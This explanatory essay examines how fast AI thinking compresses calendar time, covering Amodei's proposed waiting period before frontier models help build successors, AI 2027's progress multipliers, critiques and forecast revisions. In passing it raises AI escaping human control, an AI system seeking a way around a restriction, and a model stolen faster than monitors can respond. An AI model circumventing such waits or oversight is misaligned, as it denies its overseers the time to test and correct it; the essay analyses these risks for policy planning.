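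The two facts are compatible because a proof adds almost nothing to measured output, and most jobs involve customers, equipment, deliveries and approvals that still move at their usual speed. AI had affected the economy more through construction. Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios attributed an upward revision of that figure partly to investment in AI, such as data centres.

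We can't tell from the productivity figure whether AI is spreading slowly or just isn't much help in most jobs. If slow adoption is the cause, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of new technology suggests, productivity should pick up as organisations change how they work. If waiting and human review take up most of the time in most jobs, the figure could stay near 2% for years while mathematics continues to change from month to month.

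## Judging whether a period of months is long or short

If fast minds are at work, it is a mistake to assume that a few months are too short to matter just because the economy usually changes little in that time.

The same period is subjectively longer for a party that thinks faster. An AI system running at 10 times human speed does 1.6 to 2.5 years of thinking in 60 to 90 days, and at 100 times human speed it does 16 to 25 years. The people checking its work still have only 60 to 90 days. These figures are for a single copy of the system, and running more copies in parallel does not change them.

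### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal waiting period for frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. A company that trained a model much stronger than its predecessors would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor, which builds the next one, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already called in September for slower progress, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

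The wait should therefore be judged mainly by the human clock, because it gives people time to test a new model before that model's thinking goes into its successor. Without the wait, each copy of a new model running at 100 times human speed could put 16 years of thought into its successor before people had tested the new model for 60 days. How long the wait should last depends on what the testers need to find out.

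The model's speed affects how long some tests take. Testing it on a job that would take a person a year takes 36.5 days if the model works at 10 times human speed. A 60-day wait then leaves testers about three weeks to study the result, but a 14-day wait ends before the model is halfway through. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, proposes a similar wait of at least 10 days at first. That minimum might later rise to 90 days because stronger models may have problems that are harder to find in a short time, such as those that appear only in long jobs or large groups of AI systems.

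Fast minds can also do some of the checking. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Parekh also reports that Anthropic recently fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and that its models found many of them. But if people have to decide whether to trust the model, they can't leave all the checking to it or to closely related models.

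*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap between the 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days to competition and investor pressure. The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day wait almost laughable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI escapes human control after six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, less than three months.

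Even that may be too generous, because research doesn't stop during the wait. Suppose the old model makes research 2 times as fast as people alone, and the new one would make it 2.5 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of human research instead of 150. Once it can use the new model, it needs only 12 days to make up the difference. In general, if m₁ and m₂ are the two rates, a wait of W days costs

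delay = W × (1 − m₁/m₂).

The delay approaches the full 60 days only if the new model is far better than the old one. A fixed wait therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest, which is when Amodei most wants research to slow down.

Two more detailed estimates are also well below what simple addition would give. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait for every new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They note that Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, although the wait is only one of the measures he proposes.

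Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the wait of 60 to 90 days but wants a longer one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He would rather pause AI research altogether and negotiate a slowdown with China, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other.

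### AI 2027: a century of research in a year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, is the best-known forecast that relies on speedups. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 the company has an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence.

OpenBrain's workforce in March is 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), assumes that 200,000 automated researchers would each write about 400 tokens a second, about 76 times as fast as a person reads silently. GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast already runs slightly faster than 400 tokens a second. Kokotajlo and Lifland count the 200,000 copies as 50,000 of the best human workers, each working 30 times as fast. They specify that the 30 refers to how fast the workers finish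 tasks, not how fast they write or think.

In labour alone, that is equivalent to 1.5 million top coders. Yet in *AI 2027*, Agent-3 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only 4 times as fast as they would without AI, because coding isn't the only thing that limits research. By June they improve 10 times as fast, so the company makes about a year of progress in algorithms every month. AI progress as a whole is only about 5 times as fast, because roughly half of it normally comes from additional computing power, which still grows at its usual pace.

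Kokotajlo and Lifland call these figures progress multipliers. A multiplier of 10 means that one week with AI brings as much progress in algorithms as ten weeks without it. Both periods include the time spent waiting for experiments, so the multiplier is a different quantity from the speedup s.

They estimate the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher, one as good as the best person in the field, in four steps:

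1. Every researcher works 30 times as fast with the same number of chips, so each has only a thirtieth as much computing power per subjective hour. Based on small, informal surveys, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this cuts progress per subjective hour to 22% of its usual rate. The multiplier is then 30 × 0.22, or about 7.
2. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by another 3.
3. Making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5.
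4. Copies of one system share the same blind spots, which cuts the result roughly in half.

The answer is about 26, rounded to 25. A second survey gave 24. A third method gave 417, which was rejected as too high.

They then estimate how long each advance would take human researchers, assuming that the number of people and chips stays fixed. Few forecasts are this clear about the workforce. To convert those years into calendar time, they let the multiplier rise as the AI systems improve. If it rises by the same percentage with every human-only year of progress, a gap of G human-only years takes

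calendar time = G × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁),

where m₁ and m₂ are now the multipliers at the start and end of the gap.

| Advance | Human-only time | Multiplier | By this formula | Their simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 3.6 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
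| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 1.9 months |

The formula closely reproduces their median results. Their first figure is lower than the formula's, partly because they allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Altogether, AI does 118 years of human research in about ten months, and the advance that would take people the longest takes AI the least time.

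### Objections to the forecast

The last row of the table is the hardest to believe. If 1% of those 95 years were waiting that nobody could shorten, the waiting alone would take over 11 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that research would run into such bottlenecks if AI systems only worked faster. But they expect the systems to become perhaps a thousand times better than the best people at choosing experiments, and so to need far fewer of them. The short final step therefore depends much more on how well the systems think than on how fast.

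Their starting assumptions about waiting are also optimistic. If a 30-fold speedup in thinking makes research 7 times as fast, the thinking share f must be 0.89. Anthropic's April 2026 estimate implied an f of about 0.51, and the same speedup would then make research only twice as fast. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's estimate covers all AI progress, including the part that comes from extra chips.

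The starting date depends on a separate calculation. In one version, AI could complete coding tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and needed to reach tasks of about a year. The length of task was to double in four months at first, with each later doubling taking 15% less time than the one before. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching it takes 12 doublings and 23 months. Without the 15% reduction, it would take 48. The reduction also makes the series add up to a fixed total, as in Yudkowsky's doubling argument from 1996:

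4 + 3.4 + 2.89 + … = 26.7 months

With the shrinking doubling times modeled in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), AI would be able to do tasks of unlimited length less than four months after it could do a year's work. The blogger titotal wrote a long critique of the forecast's modeling, and the forecast now has an appendix on how much the assumption of shrinking doubling times matters.

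FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the project's timelines, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did, because of practical obstacles. It also estimated that the first two advances in the table would take about 0.55 years and one year, compared with 0.3 years each.

Another critic thinks the forecast includes too much work. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI rather than from language models. He guesses that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario involves millions. A workforce equivalent to 1.5 million people does 30 person-years of work in about ten minutes, though the research would take longer if its steps had to happen in order. Byrnes doesn't expect the new kind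 of AI for perhaps 5 to 25 years, so he predicts a longer wait for it, then much less warning before superintelligence.

### How the dates have moved

*AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year for superhuman coders to arrive, but its authors' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2030. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

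The evidence then began to point the other way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly closer again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

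The largest change came in November, when Lifland and colleagues concluded that superhuman AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 after all. They estimated that AI was already speeding up its own development as much as the scenario describes for five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

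If a forecast moves by years in either direction within 20 months, a government can't use it to decide which month to prepare for. The forecast is still a reason to prepare for the possibility that a great deal happens within a single year.

### Outrunning governments and outrunning people

For planning, the exact number of months often matters less than whether people can respond in time. Yudkowsky asks separately when events move too fast for governments, which need weeks or months to respond, and when they move too fast for individuals, who need minutes or seconds.

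In *AI 2027*, research becomes too fast for governments well before it becomes too fast for individuals. At the June multiplier of 10, AI algorithms advance by five years' worth of progress while a legislature spends six months passing a law. OpenBrain's researchers can still just about follow the work, although they wake up each morning to another week's progress and need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. If checking each day's work took three days, one team could check only 20 days of the model's work during a 60-day wait. At a multiplier of 2,000, almost two years of research would happen during eight hours of sleep, and more than a day's research would happen in a minute.

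Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The table compares some human response times with the thinking a fast mind could do in the same time.

| What people do | Physical time | Thought at s = 10 | Thought at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| React to a warning light | 0.3 seconds | 3 seconds | 30 seconds |
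| Sleep for a night | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| Build a data centre very quickly (Memphis) | 122 days | 3.3 years | 33 years |
| Test and authorise a vaccine in an emergency | 11 months | 9 years | 92 years |

A single dangerous event can happen too fast for people to respond, even if research doesn't. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal an AI model by copying it in 25 pieces from 25 servers. Each piece leaves the data centre in less than five minutes, and the whole operation takes under two hours. A monitoring system detects the theft and company leaders inform the White House, but by then the spies already have the model.

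Yudkowsky uses the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, to show how much a delay can matter. After Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The number grew this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared late. If the same growth had come from the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, growing eightfold in the 0.3 seconds a person takes to react.

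Amodei, whom Gould and Bostock quote, describes the waiting period as "a control rod" for the process by which AI automates its own development. The waiting period may be more like a reactor's delayed neutrons, since both slow a chain reaction by making part of each cycle late. Yudkowsky points out that uranium doesn't try to push the rod back out, whereas an AI system might look for a way around a restriction. A company that is afraid of falling behind might also look for one.

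### The case that the world will set the pace

Many people expect physical and organisational delays to keep events at human speed. Chip factories, power lines and shipping take months or years, and organisations change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Even the Memphis data centre took longer than Amodei's proposed wait. On this view, AI systems could do decades of thinking in 90 days, and most people would still see little more than better software.

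*AI 2027* itself supports part of this argument. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because new hardware takes a long time to produce in quantity. In their scenario, fast research can also use up the available improvements. If human researchers would reach the limits of a method after 5 to 10 years, researchers with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off.

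Slow construction protects well against threats that somebody has to build first. It helps little against a stolen model or a new way of breaking into computers, because these use machines and networks that already exist. Slow institutions can also make matters worse. A hospital that takes two years to adopt a new diagnostic system may take just as long to replace vulnerable software, while an attacker needs nobody's approval. The pace of the outside world therefore limits what a fast mind can build in 90 days more than it limits the damage that mind could do.

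### A checklist for months and years

These questions apply to any claim that something is months or years away, or that a period of months is safely short.

1. Who is thinking during this period, and how fast? Multiply the time by s only for them. Everyone else gets the calendar time.
2. Does the number already include faster researchers? The human-only years in *Takeoff Forecast* do not, so they need converting. Its calendar dates do, and dividing them by s would count the speedup twice.
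3. What does the speedup measure? In *AI 2027*, finishing tasks 30 times as fast makes progress only 4 times as fast.
4. What has to be built, grown, tested or approved before the period ends? If those waits take longer than the period, faster thinking won't be enough.
5. Who has to respond, and how long do they need? Ninety days may be plenty for a security team but too short for a legislature.
6. If the period is a pause, what continues during it? Older models, rival companies and chip factories may all keep going.
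7. How accurate have the forecaster's earlier dates been? Todd found that things AI company leaders expected within six months usually made better forecasts if one allowed 6 to 18.
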